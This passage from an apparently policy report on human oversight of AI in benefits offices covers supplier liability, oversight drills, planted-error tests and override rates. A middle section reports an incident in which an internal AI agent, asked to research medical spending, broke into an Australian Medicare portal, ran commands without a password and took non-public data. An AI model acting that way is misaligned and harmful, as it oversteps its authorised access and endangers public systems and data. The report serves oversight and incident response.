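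English courts will not enforce a payment for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Bauer assumes that courts could accept the upkeep of a human fallback as such an interest, but he knows of no court that has done so. His model is therefore circular, because courts will recognise the interest only if clients are paying for real fallbacks, and clients will pay for them only if they expect courts to enforce the promises. A market can settle into a state where both happen or a worse one where neither does. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, suppliers can no longer afford large promises, and the market may stay in the worse state even after the insurers return.

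Bauer used a computer to check part of the logic, but this does not show that his assumptions are true. He based the model's figures on legal sources and his own earlier work, and did not estimate them from real contracts. His compliance firm and his book for practitioners, which is based on this research, could both benefit if companies accept the argument, and he discloses these interests.

The argument gives a client good reason to distrust a supplier that refuses to risk any money. But "only" seems too strong. Bauer himself excludes work that a client can check by a fixed procedure, and recalculating a benefit from payslips comes close to that. The office could also ask the supplier's experts to decide 100 claims tomorrow morning with the AI switched off. A supplier might borrow staff for a test it knew about, but this would be harder if the tests came without warning. Payment after a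 failure would go to the office, and the claimant would still need someone to decide her claim.

### The Medicare portal and a breach nobody noticed

A promise to pay for failures does little good if nobody discovers them. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that a human overseer can intervene only if she recognises that something is wrong and has the means to act on it. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and nobody seems to have known for almost eight weeks.

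OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a health research institute, but failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal program files and settings, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

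| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in America) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing past activity | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
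| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been informed | 92 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the discovery date, and Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI e-mailed an address for public reports of security problems, which staff checked once a day. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, so the company had other ways to reach the government.

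Australian government systems did not detect the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an investigation would also examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Services Australia had the authority to close its own portal, but for 12 weeks it knew of no reason to. During that time, anyone else who found the same weakness could probably have used it.

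OpenAI was not supplying the portal, so no contract would have required it to report the breach. Better detection shortened the delay in a later case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a company under investigation.

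On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It published the recommendations without the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian. So the public does not know how the review explained the failure of the portal's defences. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes plans for compulsory reporting of breaches, independent checks of advanced models and a new safety regulator. But the recommendation on reporting, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is only to "consider" compulsory reporting within a set time, and the government has not announced the time limit.

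The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI systems. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. But nobody had formally reported a crime, so the police had not investigated, and that conclusion is largely untested.

Without waiting for the legislation, a benefits office should use its contract to require the supplier to report any suspected fault within, say, 24 hours of discovering it, even if the cause is still unknown. The supplier should report by telephone, to a number that somebody at the office answers at night, because an e-mail sent within the deadline might not be read until Monday.

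### Drills for stopping, correcting and repairing

The office also needs to test its own powers before it depends on them. It can practise a hold on refusals and reductions in the live service with almost no disruption. If letters and payments go out at night, for example, a hold from two to three in the afternoon delays nobody. It should practise stopping the whole system on a copy first.

A useful drill starts with a report from a reviewer and ends when nothing more can reach a claimant. The office records when the responsible person heard about the problem, when she gave the order to stop and when the last program stopped. If she heard after three hours and the software stopped two minutes after her order, a faster switch would help very little. Somebody should also inspect that night's outgoing files, because a control panel may show "stopped" while another system is still sending letters.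 Some drills should take place at a weekend, with the deputy in charge and the supplier out of reach. If the office uses an AI agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and confirm that the agent's next request fails.

The office can test correction by inventing a claimant whose benefit goes into an account the office controls. It enters the claimant's earnings as £1,400 instead of the correct £700, lets the software end the benefit, and has a colleague phone to complain without using official terms. The reviewer should then correct the figure. The office checks that the correction reaches the payment, the letter, the housing department and any record of a debt. It checks them all again a week later, because a system that still holds £1,400 may copy it back over the correct figure. The other departments need to know about the test so they can remove the invented claimant afterwards.

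A similar test with an invented visa holder would probably have revealed the problem at Australia's Department of Home Affairs before it affected Mr D.

A rehearsed repair takes more preparation. A technician copies 10,000 old cases and alters 100 of the copies so that each counts a payslip twice. Colleagues aren't told which cases were altered and receive only a few complaints that earnings look too high. They have to preserve the evidence, get the earlier version from the supplier, find the affected cases and calculate the arrears, stopping just before any letter or payment goes out. If they find 90 of the 100, the ten they missed may have something in common, such as coming from a different application form. The hours they spend also show whether the 1,125 extra hours in the responsible person's mandate are realistic. If the supplier promised to restore a version in four hours and takes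 nine days, the rehearsal reveals the breach of contract without harming any claimant.

### Planted errors and override rates

To test its reviewers, the office puts cases with a known wrong recommendation into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. It must withdraw every planted case before the decision takes effect. Invented claimants are safer than altered copies of real files. The program that sends out decisions should also block planted cases automatically, in case somebody forgets to remove one.

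Suppose the office plants 50 errors over four weeks, among about 6,000 real recommendations to refuse or reduce a benefit. Full reviews of the planted cases take 12.5 hours altogether. If the reviewers catch 30, they catch an estimated 60% of such errors. With only 50 cases, this estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If the software made 300 wrong recommendations in a week, reviewers at this level would miss about 120, and the interval gives a range of 84 to 162. With 200 planted errors and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

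The estimate depends on which errors the office plants. Reviewers might catch all 25 errors in which the software counted a payslip twice, but only 5 of 25 in which it misread a medical report. The combined rate of 60% would describe neither kind. The office should therefore plant errors like those it has found in practice and report the rate for each kind separately. It also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

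Reviewers should know that the tests take place, but not which cases are planted. The results are unsuitable for judging individuals because, with 14 reviewers, each would see only three or four planted errors. If the whole group misses one kind of error, the likely reason is that their screens don't show the evidence, they have too little time, or they trust the machine too readily (automation bias).

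These tests also help in interpreting the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Either of the following weeks at the benefits office could have a rate of 1%.

| 1,500 recommendations to refuse or reduce | Wrong recommendations | Errors reviewers catch | Override rate | Wrong decisions that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 15 | 15 | 1% | 0 |
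| Faulty software, passive reviewers | 300 | 15 | 1% | 285 |

The override rate is the same in both weeks, so the office cannot use it to tell which week it is in. The weekly samples of finished decisions would help if the people checking them found the errors themselves. Planted errors do not depend on the checkers finding them, because the office already knows the right answers. The careful reviewers would catch nearly all of 50 planted errors, and the passive ones would catch two or three.
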